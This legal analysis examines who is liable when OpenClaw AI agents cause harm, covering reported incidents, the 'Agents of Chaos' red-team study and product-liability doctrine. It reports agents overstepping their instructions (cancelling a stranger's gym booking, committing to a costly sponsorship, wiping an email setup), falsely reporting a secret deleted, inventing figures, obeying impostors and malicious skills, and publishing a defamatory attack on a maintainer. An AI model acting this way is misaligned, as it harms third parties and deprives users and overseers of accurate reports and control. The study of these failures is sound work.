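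Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. According to 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the ABC report, this was because the booking software checked who was joining the list, but not who was cancelling a place. The other customer would have to rejoin at the back. The agent apologised to Andrew, and he had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

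Andrew asked whether it was possible to move to the front of the queue, and most human assistants would have answered before doing anything. His question was not entirely innocent, since moving to the front means getting ahead of other people, but he never asked the agent to remove anyone, as Sharma (2026) stresses in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*. None of OpenClaw's declared limits rules out booking a gym class, so the agent exceeded its instructions while its user stayed within the limits.

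One stranger lost a place on a waiting list for a gym class. Sharma calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack. The loss was small, but the same action on a hospital's waiting list could be very serious. The supplier of the booking software also contributed by leaving out a permission check. The agent can't be liable because software is not a legal person. According to 紫牛新闻, legal experts considered it unclear under Australian law whether the user, the AI developer or the software supplier would be liable.

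Schneier, Sharma, 紫牛新闻 and Bonk (2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*) all rely on the ABC, so their four retellings should count as one source. The ABC's evidence included Andrew's record of the chat. Some people online have doubted that the incident happened, and a log from the gym's software would show whether it did.

#### The 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw in late January. At first it sent him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts.

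The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reprints the full Bloomberg story, in which Steinberger responded to criticism of the software's security by saying that the main breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines, and that the project was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". That explanation doesn't fit Boyd's case very well. Boyd writes software for a living, and he later added his own security patches to OpenClaw's code. He had begun with a modest task before widening the agent's access.

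The story does not explain why the agent sent the messages. The cause could have been a bug, a setting Boyd had chosen, or the model's output, and a different person would be responsible in each case. The figure of 500 messages also comes from Boyd. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) states it as fact in the headline, but this is the same Bloomberg story, so it does not confirm the number. Boyd's message history would show how many messages the agent sent and to whom, and OpenClaw's transcript might show why.

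The Bloomberg story also quotes Michael Freeman, of the security firm Armis, as saying that attackers had breached some of the firm's customers through OpenClaw. This claim is even harder to assess because he gave no details, so nobody can say whether those customers had ignored the limits.

### When the instructions were vague or very broad

#### The dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to explore what his AI agent could do. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms", in the news agency AFP's paraphrase. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on their users' behalf, and began screening candidates. Luo said he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically" (AFP report in The Star, *Hot bots*, 2026).

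It is debatable whether this agent exceeded its instructions. Luo had not said which platforms he meant, and a dating site is a platform. Most people would still expect an assistant to check before creating a dating profile for them. There is no sign that Luo used the agent beyond its stated limits. The profile had not yet produced a match, and he suffered little beyond some embarrassment. Luo is the only source for what he told the agent.

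More seriously, AFP found that a popular profile on the same site, under the name "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She had not consented and wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought someone had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her photographs. If he is right, the agent did what its user intended, and that user is mainly responsible.

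David Krueger of the University of Montreal told AFP that when an agent misbehaves, the question is whether the cause was poor design or an explicit order from the user. In Luo's case, the cause may be neither, since his agent may have worked as its developers intended and he certainly didn't tell it to misbehave.

#### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the change takes part, so in February 2026 he rejected a code submission from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun.

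The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his account of the incident, says the agent had searched for his past work and personal information, and that it presented invented details as fact. The post accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity. The agent later published an apology, but it kept sending code requests to other projects.

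The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called it a social experiment. Shambaugh's follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, reproduces much of the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and answered the agent's reports of negative feedback with "you should act more professional." The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

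The operator had followed some of the most important security advice. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the user's own) and had its own accounts. This kept the operator's personal data safe but did not protect Shambaugh. Many of OpenClaw's declared limits likewise protect the user's files and passwords, and a user can respect all of these limits while the agent harms a stranger.

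It is also not obvious that the agent exceeded its instructions. Nobody had told it to attack anyone, but the operator had told it to respond without asking, so it had few limits to exceed. The agent's personality file, which OpenClaw sends to the model with each request, also included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary". Shambaugh pointed out that the file was in ordinary English and contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

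The software author's share of the blame depends partly on where those lines came from. OpenClaw's default personality file contains text inviting the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. If the operator wrote that line, the attack resulted from the operator's own configuration. If the agent added it, a default feature of the software had made the agent more combative without anyone choosing that.

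The attack was published, so evidence of the harm does not rest on one person's word, but the account of the operator's role does. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent had acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human had written it while pretending to be an AI. He based the first figure partly on 59 hours of continuous activity and on research and writing too fast for a person. Against that figure, the operator was anonymous, had released no full logs and had reason to play down any involvement. These are one man's estimates, but it counts in their favour that Shambaugh, the victim, thought the version kindest to the operator was the most likely.

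The damage done by the post is hard to measure. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports Shambaugh's observation that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent.

### When the agent did the task badly

An agent can also stay within the task it was given and still get it wrong. One user gave OpenClaw confidential financial documents for a company's board. The user spent more than eight hours setting it up, then hours more correcting its output, which contained wrong figures, made-up data and contradictions. The user then asked Steinberger for a refund.

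The user had paid Steinberger nothing. Steinberger posted the request on X and offered a full refund, "rounded up to zero". When another commenter objected that many jurisdictions provide remedies for damage, he pointed to the licence, which supplies the software "as is". Claw Times took these details from a report in Business Insider.

The user had asked for a refund of tokens, the small units of text that model providers charge for. *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter article about OpenClaw, notes that the software is free but the companies hosting the models may charge for each token. So if the user paid for the faulty output, the money probably went to a model provider, leaving Steinberger with nothing to refund.

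This user crossed no obvious limit. OpenClaw's documentation permits business use, and most of its limits are about access and security. None obviously covers the accuracy of financial figures. Anyone preparing board papers should arguably check the numbers, and this user did, which is probably why the reported loss was only time and tokens. If the figures had reached the board and led to a bad decision, the company could have lost far more. Sending the papers to an outside model provider may also have broken the company's own confidentiality rules, whether or not the output was correct.

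The evidence is weak. It consists of an unnamed person's message, which Steinberger published and two news outlets described. A commenter suggested that the user's agent had written the message, and Steinberger answered "Very likely." Nobody has published the documents or the agent's transcript.

### When a stranger wrote the skill

Users can add skills from ClawHub, a public directory that anyone can contribute to. Yellow, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the researcher Paul McCarty identified 386 malicious skills there. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat*, a critical blog post, puts the number at up to 900. A malicious skill can steal whatever the agent has access to, such as saved passwords or private files.

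The higher number may include false alarms. OpenClaw reported closing more than 700 moderation issues for ClawHub in one month, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged as suspicious. These are also counts of skills, so they don't measure how many people installed one, how many of those people lost data, or what the data was worth. A court would need that information for each claimant.

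The person who wrote the malicious skill is the main wrongdoer but is often impossible to find, which leaves the user and the project as the parties who could be held responsible. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to treat skills as trusted code, so someone who installed an unknown author's skill without checking it went beyond the declared limits. But the user found the skill in the project's own directory, and many users can't read code well enough to check it. The agent followed the skill author's instructions, which the user knew nothing about.

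### The "Agents of Chaos" study

The cases above depend on what the people involved chose to reveal. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set out to produce failures under observation, and they published the conversations. For their paper, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), they set up six OpenClaw agents, four using the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus. Each agent had a virtual machine and access to Discord, a group chat service, and most of the tests also involved email. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it.

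For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. The main failures included these:

- A researcher who was not the owner asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox online, and the owner had to reinstall the agent's access to it.
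- An agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine of them.
- An agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. (The research team had invented the number.)
- Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days after a researcher told them to keep answering each other. This used about 60,000 tokens, probably worth a few dollars at most.
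- An agent accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted the files that held its memory and settings.
- In a test after the two weeks had ended, an agent emailed a false accusation against a named man to its whole contact list.

In other tests, the agents would not forge the sender of an email, change bank details in stored messages or pass a malicious announcement on to other agents. Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the agents acted on their own. The agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even after an owner had told one of them to work independently. Bugs in OpenClaw's scheduling at the time may partly explain this.

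The study was designed to establish that such failures were possible under realistic conditions. It did not estimate how often they happen.

#### OpenClaw's objection

Steinberger complained on the OpenClaw blog that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, granted administrator rights and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He also pointed to the limit of one trusted person per agent.

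He is right that the study went beyond the declared limits. The agents were meant to be used by one trusted person, but twenty people were trying to break them, and the agents' administrator rights made some failures worse. His point about the sandbox is weaker. Each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, away from anybody's personal files, although the researchers may not have used OpenClaw's own sandbox inside it. Shapira and colleagues note that an agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, passwords and services there, so in that respect their agents had less access than an ordinary user's.

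The one-person limit also doesn't stop strangers from reaching an agent that reads email. One researcher disabled an agent's email server just by sending it email. Even if a user never shares the agent, anyone who knows the address of a connected inbox can send it text.

#### What the study concludes about responsibility

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when an agent wiped its email setup. They consider the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted use of the command line, and the model provider whose training left it open to persuasion. They do not choose among these, and conclude that under current designs, responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable".

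This seems too pessimistic for the study's own example. The study lists unrestricted use of the command line among the research team's setup choices, so it is odd to hold that against OpenClaw's developers here. The conversation also shows where the safeguard failed. Before wiping its email setup, the agent asked for confirmation from the researcher who wanted the email deleted and never consulted the owner. A court with these facts could at least compare the owner's choice of settings with the software's lack of a reliable way to recognise its owner.

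The study also calls on those who build and deploy agents to state what human oversight exists, what it can realistically achieve and which failures remain. On the law, it points to product liability for defective designs, and to unjust enrichment, under which a court can make a company give up profits it gained unfairly at someone else's expense. Unjust enrichment would be of little use against an author who gives the software away and has made no profit from it.

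### The cases compared

| Case | Did the user exceed the limits? | Did the agent exceed its instructions? | Harm | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted email | No | Yes | Lost email, amount unknown | The user, with a screenshot |
| Gym waiting list | No | Yes | A stranger lost first place | Andrew, with a chat record; every report relies on the ABC |
| 500 messages | Apparently not | Yes, for unknown reasons | Nuisance to a couple and their contacts | Boyd's word only |
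| Luo's dating profile | No | Debatable, as the request was vague | Embarrassment | Luo's word for what he asked |
| Chong's photographs | Probably, through a fake account | No sign of it | Use of her image without consent | AFP and Chong; the cause is an expert's guess |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Not the main technical ones | Debatable, as the instructions were very broad | Public attack on his reputation | Public posts; an anonymous operator's word for the instructions |
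| Board papers | No clear limit applied | No, it did the task badly | Hours of work and the cost of tokens | An unnamed user's message, reported second-hand |
| Malicious skills | Yes, if the user had not checked the skill | Yes, it followed the skill's author | Unknown | Counts of skills, with no count of victims |
| "Agents of Chaos" | Yes, deliberately | Yes, it often obeyed people other than its owner | A broken email setup, deleted files and leaked test data | Twenty researchers, with published conversations |

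## Deciding whether the use was foreseeable

If an agent causes harm while someone is using it outside its declared limits, the developer will probably argue that it could not have expected anyone to use the software that way. Because this argument is about the user's conduct, it doesn't help the developer much with the deleted inbox or the gym waiting list, where the users asked for ordinary things and the agents did something else. In those cases the dispute is over whether the developer should have expected the agent's behaviour, and there is much less case law on that.

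### The American rule on unintended uses

American manufacturers are responsible for the uses they could reasonably expect, not only the ones they intended. Under comment m to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a claim about design or warnings can succeed only if a seller could reasonably have foreseen the use that led to the harm. Sellers don't have to take precautions against every conceivable kind of abuse.

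Comment p covers misuse, modification and alteration. Depending on the facts, misuse can affect a claim in any of these ways:

- It can bar the claim. If the use was so unusual, and so costly to guard against, that the maker had no duty to do anything about it, the product was not defective. Someone who had OpenClaw run a home dialysis machine might well lose on this ground.
- It can break causation. Suppose the agent's control page has a flaw in its password check, but the user had posted the password on a public forum and the attacker simply typed it in. The flaw is a real defect that did not cause this harm.
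- It can reduce damages. If a defect and the user's carelessness both contributed, most states lower the user's award by the user's share of the fault.

The difference matters most to third parties. If misuse means there was no defect, the client whose invoice went to the wrong person has no product liability claim against the author either, even though the client misused nothing. If misuse only reduces the user's damages, the client still has a claim. States also differ on who has to prove misuse, and the Restatement leaves that to them.

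### Cases on unexpected uses

In 1969, two teenage girls in Maryland decided that a lit candle wasn't scented, so one of them poured Faberge's Tigress cologne onto it, a little below the flame. The cologne, which was about 82 percent alcohol, ignited and burned the other girl, Nancy Moran, who was standing nearby. The bottle carried no warning about fire, although the spray version of the same cologne did, and testimony from two Faberge officials indicated that the company knew of the danger.

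A jury awarded Nancy and her father about $29,700, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. In *Moran v. Williams* (1974), the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland upheld the judge's decision. The court described the issue as whether Faberge should have foreseen that two teenage girls would pour cologne on a burning candle to scent it, and with the issue described that way, Faberge was bound to win.

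In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), the Court of Appeals of Maryland, the state's highest court, restored the verdict. It held that the maker need not have foreseen the exact accident, as long as the harm fell within "a general field of danger which should have been anticipated". Homes contain both cologne and flames, so Faberge could expect the two to come into contact, perhaps when a woman at her dressing table lit a cigarette near an open bottle. The jury could consider Tigress's 27 years without an accident but did not have to treat that record as decisive.

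This test is generous to claimants, partly because the precaution was so cheap. The court observed that adding a few words to a label costs next to nothing, so the balance of burden against risk almost always favours warning about a hidden danger. This reasoning is weaker when the claimant wants an expensive redesign. Judge O'Donnell, who dissented, accepted the general principle but went through earlier cases in which the maker had more information about the risk. One furniture polish company already knew of 32 young children who had swallowed its product.

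The opinion also discusses *Katz v. Arundel* (1959), which is closer to OpenClaw's situation. A homeowner covering his cellar floor with ready-mix concrete did not know that he should protect his skin from its caustic chemicals. The supplier made the concrete for professionals, who knew about the danger, and the homeowner lost because the courts held that the supplier could not have foreseen a do-it-yourself user. Steinberger's remark that OpenClaw was "not meant for non-technical users" is the same argument.

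By 1975, however, the Court of Appeals of Maryland thought Katz might win if he sued again, because shops now sold ready-mix concrete widely to amateurs. Who actually bought the concrete mattered more than what the supplier intended. OpenClaw's audience broadened in much the same way, but it took only months.

Marketing can make a misuse easier to foresee. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a tyre with a proven safe limit of 85 miles per hour lost its tread on a Mercury Cougar travelling at over 100. The driver died and his passenger was injured. Ford argued that this was abnormal use, but a federal appeals court applying Louisiana law disagreed. Ford had sold a very powerful car with an obvious appeal to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to exceed 85, and it had to warn them about the tread or otherwise reduce the danger. A packager that advertises an agent to people without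 technical skills would have a similar problem if it blamed them for not understanding the settings.

In *Daniell v. Ford* (1984), a woman sued Ford after she climbed into the trunk of a Ford LTD intending to end her life and spent nine days locked inside. She argued that the trunk should have had an inside release and that Ford should have warned her of the danger. A federal judge in New Mexico ruled for Ford without a trial. He held that this use of a trunk was unforeseeable, and that Ford had no duty to warn her of a danger she already knew about. He relied mostly on her intention, and distinguished her from someone trapped by accident.

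Accidentally getting locked in a car trunk was foreseeable enough for regulators to act on. Since September 2001, federal safety rules have required new passenger cars to have a release inside the trunk, which would have helped Daniell too. Her case therefore depends a good deal on whether a court describes the danger as a suicide attempt in a trunk or as a person locked in one.

### Altered machines and modified code

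Anyone may copy and change open-source code, so the version that causes harm may not be the one its author published. New York's highest court has decided two well-known cases about altered machines.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the manufacturer had fitted a plastic moulding machine with a safety gate to keep hands away from the moulds. The factory that bought it was moulding beads onto a cord, and cut a hole in the gate so that the cord could pass through. A 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole and was badly hurt. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because its duty to build a safe machine did not require it to build one that nobody could tamper with. When somebody else disables a key safety feature and this causes the injury, the manufacturer is not responsible, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

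*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) limited the effect of that rule. Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his right hand and lower forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard, but someone had removed it. Hobart learned that many customers were removing the guards and began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962, but this one had none. The court held that removing a guard can defeat a claim about the design without defeating a claim for failure to warn. It reasoned that a warning costs far less than a guard nobody can remove.

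Now suppose a packager copies OpenClaw's code, deletes the check on who may message the agent, and rents out the result. Under *Robinson*, a customer harmed through the missing check would have a design claim against the packager but not against the author. It would be fairly easy to prove the change, because an expert can compare the packager's code with the official release line by line. (The packager may have to hand its version over first, since the MIT licence does not oblige it to publish changes.)

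Several things could weaken the author's position:

- *Robinson* protects a maker whose safety feature somebody else disabled. If OpenClaw runs commands without an approval prompt by default, as its documentation states, a packager that leaves this alone has disabled nothing.
- Changing a setting is not obviously an alteration. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same New York court allowed a claim over a forklift whose overhead guard was removable, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had deliberately made it usable without the guard. An author who supplies a switch for turning off a protection is in a similar position.
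- After *Liriano*, an author who knows that packagers commonly open the gateway to the internet may have to warn about it, even if the packagers are to blame for the design.
- Other states need not follow *Robinson*. Under the Restatement's comment p, a foreseeable modification can count in deciding whether the original design was defective, and an author who publishes code for others to modify can hardly be surprised when they do.

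In *Liriano*, the manufacturer could have put the warning on a plate fixed to the grinder. A notice in source code is easier to lose because a packager can delete it or hide it behind a new interface. Deciding whether an author did enough by warning the packager is harder than deciding whether it should have warned at all.

An agent can also alter itself. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for example, may have added the line "Don't stand down" to its own personality file. *Robinson* involved a third party who knowingly bypassed a safety feature. If the agent wrote that line, no third party was involved, and the author would struggle to call the result somebody else's modification.

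Skills are more like spare parts. In *May v. Air & Liquid Systems Corp*, the Court of Appeals of Maryland held that manufacturers must sometimes warn about asbestos parts they did not supply. The court limited this duty to cases where asbestos was a critical part of the manufacturer's pumps and maintenance workers had to handle it. The comparison is imperfect because OpenClaw can run without any particular stranger's skill. But the project runs the directory where users find skills, and the pump makers had no such connection with the replacement parts.

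Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. A packager who supplies a heavily changed copy is therefore in much the same position as under *Robinson*.

### The EU's definition of foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not in accordance with the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Because the intended purpose includes the conditions of use, breaking a setup rule can be misuse even when the task is ordinary. A family sharing one OpenClaw agent might be an example if its members do not all trust one another.

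The part about other systems goes beyond the American cases, which are all about what people did with a product, and it suits agents well. "Agents of Chaos" describes two agents that kept answering each other, so anyone now designing an agent that can send messages should expect it to encounter another agent.

The definition serves a different purpose from the American doctrine, though. A Maryland jury decides after an accident whether the maker should pay, whereas the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse in advance and describe them in the instructions. The Act does not itself entitle an injured person to damages. According to its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles), providers also need not give a system extra training just to deal with foreseeable misuse.

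A European claimant seeking damages would turn to the Product Liability Directive. Under its recitals, reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behaviour of someone who loses concentration while operating a machine. A tired user who approves the wrong action would fit that description quite well, but a user who lets an agent handle the company's payroll after reading advice against it might not.

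### How generally to describe the harm

The two Maryland courts disagreed about the cologne mainly because they described the accident differently. The same thing happens with an agent. Here is the gym incident at three levels of detail:

| Description | Could the developer foresee it? |
|---|---|
| The agent cancels a stranger's place on a gym waiting list, because the booking software doesn't check who is cancelling | Hardly |
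| The agent has a goal and access to an online service, and harms another customer of that service in pursuing the goal | Probably |
| The agent does something that nobody wanted | Certainly |

A defendant will argue for the top row and a claimant for a lower one. The legal scholar William Prosser, whom the Court of Appeals of Maryland quoted, thought the problem might have no clean solution. In one sense "almost nothing is entirely unforeseeable", but in another nothing is entirely foreseeable, because nobody can predict every detail. The court's survey of earlier decisions rather supports him. Judges had found it foreseeable that a baby would drink furniture polish, but not that a housewife would splash cleaning fluid into her eye. They had disagreed about whether it was foreseeable that a car would be in a collision.

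A useful way to choose a level is to start from the precaution that the claimant says was missing. Learned Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, and most precautions prevent more than one kind of accident. If a precaution with burden B would prevent n different accidents, each with probability p and loss L, leaving it out is negligent when

B < p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

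Suppose an agent shows an approval prompt before it cancels or deletes anything belonging to someone else, and the prompt costs each user $10 worth of time a year (these numbers are invented). If the yearly chance of the gym accident is one in a million and the loss is $50, the expected loss is a two-hundredth of a cent, and nobody would add a prompt for that. But the same prompt would also prevent many other accidents. If these together have a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and an average loss of $4,000, the expected loss is $20, which is more than the $10 cost, so the developer should have included the prompt.

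The top row of the table is too narrow because it leaves out nearly all of that sum. The bottom row is too broad because the only precaution against everything an agent might do wrong is not to release it, which makes B the entire value of the software. The middle row describes a danger that a developer could take specific precautions against. That description fits both the Maryland test and the American Law Institute's general rule that people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful.

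This approach is vulnerable to hindsight. After an accident, a claimant's lawyer can nearly always think of a precaution that would have prevented it, then describe the danger to match. The best check is evidence from before the accident. There is plenty for prompt injection, including OpenClaw's own documentation, but there was less for an agent that tests a flaw in a gym's booking system by using it on a real customer.

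Some scholars doubt that foreseeability can be used to assign responsibility for AI at all. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that a system's autonomy obscures both foreseeability and intent, and so protects the people around it from liability. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the AI creates further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user asked for nothing unlawful, and the developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use observable features of the system, such as its safety architecture, as evidence of the human choices behind it. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), they go further and recommend replacing the inquiry into causation with strict or no-fault schemes.

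Their example is about copyright, where a lot depends on who did the copying and what they knew. Negligence is easier for claimants to establish, because a developer can be careless about a whole class of accidents without knowing which one will happen. California's AB 316 also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a developer can argue that it could not have expected the harm.

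### The argument in "Acting with AI"

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's claim that courts can solve the problem by describing the harm in general terms. Nobody can predict which false statement a model will produce or which tools an agent will pick, but failures of AI systems to do what people want are foreseeable as a class, and in Lior's view that may be enough.

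Yao accepts this up to a point. General foreseeability helps to show that a developer owed some duty of care, but a court can't use it to divide the fault between the developer and the user. The user could also foresee, in the same general way, that the agent might go wrong.

Yao's alternative is to examine the log of the interaction and find the step that did the harm. A court would ask:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
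2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Was the step high-risk (irreversible, legally significant, harmful to third parties or outside the user's usual environment), and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

One of Yao's examples comes from a New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay for the sponsorship, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

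Heyneman had set a goal, and buying a sponsorship is a means of getting into Davos, so the first two answers are yes. The third depends on his settings. The fourth is also yes, since the agent made a large financial commitment without asking. Yao compares this with hiring an independent contractor, who chooses how to do the job. The client is generally not responsible for the contractor's wrongdoing. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable if the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

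If no chain connects the harmful step to the user's goal, Yao calls it autonomous drift. The agent is then comparable to an employee who abandons the job to pursue his own business, for which the employer is not liable. Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for designing an agent that could drift without checking back.

The reply to Lior is correct, and the questions would help in practice, for example with the attack on Shambaugh, where the operator had authorised blogging but had not reviewed the post. The contractor comparison is less convincing. A client normally escapes liability because the injured person can sue the contractor instead. An agent cannot be sued, so moving its share of the liability to the developer is a policy choice that the comparison alone doesn't justify. A client can also be liable for carelessly choosing an unsuitable contractor, and someone who ignored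 a developer's advice on who should use the agent seems to be in a similar position.

Yao's treatment of evidence also suits hosted agents better than OpenClaw. Yao would have courts hold missing or unreliable logs against whoever controlled the logging, and assumes this will usually be the developer or deployer. But OpenClaw keeps its transcripts on the user's machine, so if the user or the agent deletes them, a court could hold that against the user.

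Yao derives a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers from these ideas. An agent should ask before high-risk actions, show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode takes on more of the fault, but an instruction to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing accusations against a stranger. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

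### When an unexpected use becomes a known one

What a developer can foresee changes while people are using its product. In November 2025, Steinberger could have argued that only programmers would use his project. By early February 2026, the exposed control pages were in the news. Someone who installed OpenClaw in March and exposed it to the internet therefore has a stronger argument that the mistake was foreseeable than someone who did the same in December.

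Even without such reports, popularity matters because rare mistakes happen more often as the number of users grows. A mistake that one user in 10,000 makes will probably not occur among 100 users, but about 100 in a million users will make it. The foundation's own remarks about builders who had never written code are much stronger evidence of foreseeability than GitHub stars, because they show what the project knew about its users.

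A developer's warning against a use also shows that it foresaw the use. Steinberger's email to CNBC, which said his software was not for non-technical users, helps show that he declared a limit, but also that he expected people to cross it. He would have had little reason to give the warning if no non-technical users were likely to try the software. Warnings from outsiders, such as security firms, are less direct evidence, but they help show what a developer should have known.

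Does the developer then have to warn people who already have the software? Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller or distributor is liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. That requires all of the following:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
- The seller can identify those who need the warning, and can assume that they are unaware of the risk.
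- It can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

New York recognises such a duty, as the court noted in *Liriano*, but not every state does. The section also applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products, and the developers of a free project may argue that they are not.

For OpenClaw, the risk and the small burden of a warning would be fairly easy to show by February 2026. Identifying users is harder because nobody has to register, but the project doesn't need their names if it can put a notice in the software itself. It was publishing new releases every two or three days on average, and a notice in one of them would reach everyone who updates. It might still miss the customers of a packager that had replaced the interface, and it would miss people who never update.

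The section 10 duty also matters less for software that is released often than for a meat grinder Hobart sold in 1961 and could not change afterward. A software project distributes its product again each time it publishes a new version, and a court can judge that version by what the developers knew when they released it. A claimant who installed OpenClaw in April could therefore rely on what happened in February without using section 10.

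Warning people is a smaller obligation than repairing the product. Under section 11, an American seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it, though a seller that chooses to recall one can be liable for doing so carelessly. The EU's new directive is stricter about software, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by a missing safety update if supplying the update was within its control.

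### The misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known attempt to use a misuse defence for AI is in a lawsuit over a chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help him draft a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

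*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had blamed the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT in a San Francisco filing. In the passage quoted by Futurism, the company says his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". The wording is broad enough to cover misuse as a complete defence, as a break in causation and as a reason to reduce damages. Defendants often plead this broadly at the start of a case, so the filing doesn't show which of these OpenAI will rely on at trial.

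OpenAI's defence relies partly on the limits it set for ChatGPT's use. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* notes that the company's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Breaking that rule may make a use unauthorised, but it doesn't make it unforeseeable. If anything, the rule is evidence that OpenAI had considered that someone might use ChatGPT this way.

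*Daniell* is probably the most helpful precedent for OpenAI, because the judge gave so much weight to the woman's own intention. But the trunk only stayed shut, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT's replies contributed to their son's death. The Raines would presumably prefer the general description in *Moran*. A company offering conversation to millions of people could expect some of them to be distressed teenagers, whatever it could have known about their son.

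OpenAI has also used a narrow description in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company argues that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered that *Raine* and related lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated before a single judge. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 lawsuits, including *Raine*, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that they were on hold until a trial judge was assigned.

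By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If OpenAI wins that point, the families would lose their strict product liability claims. They could still sue for negligence, and the court would again have to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen.

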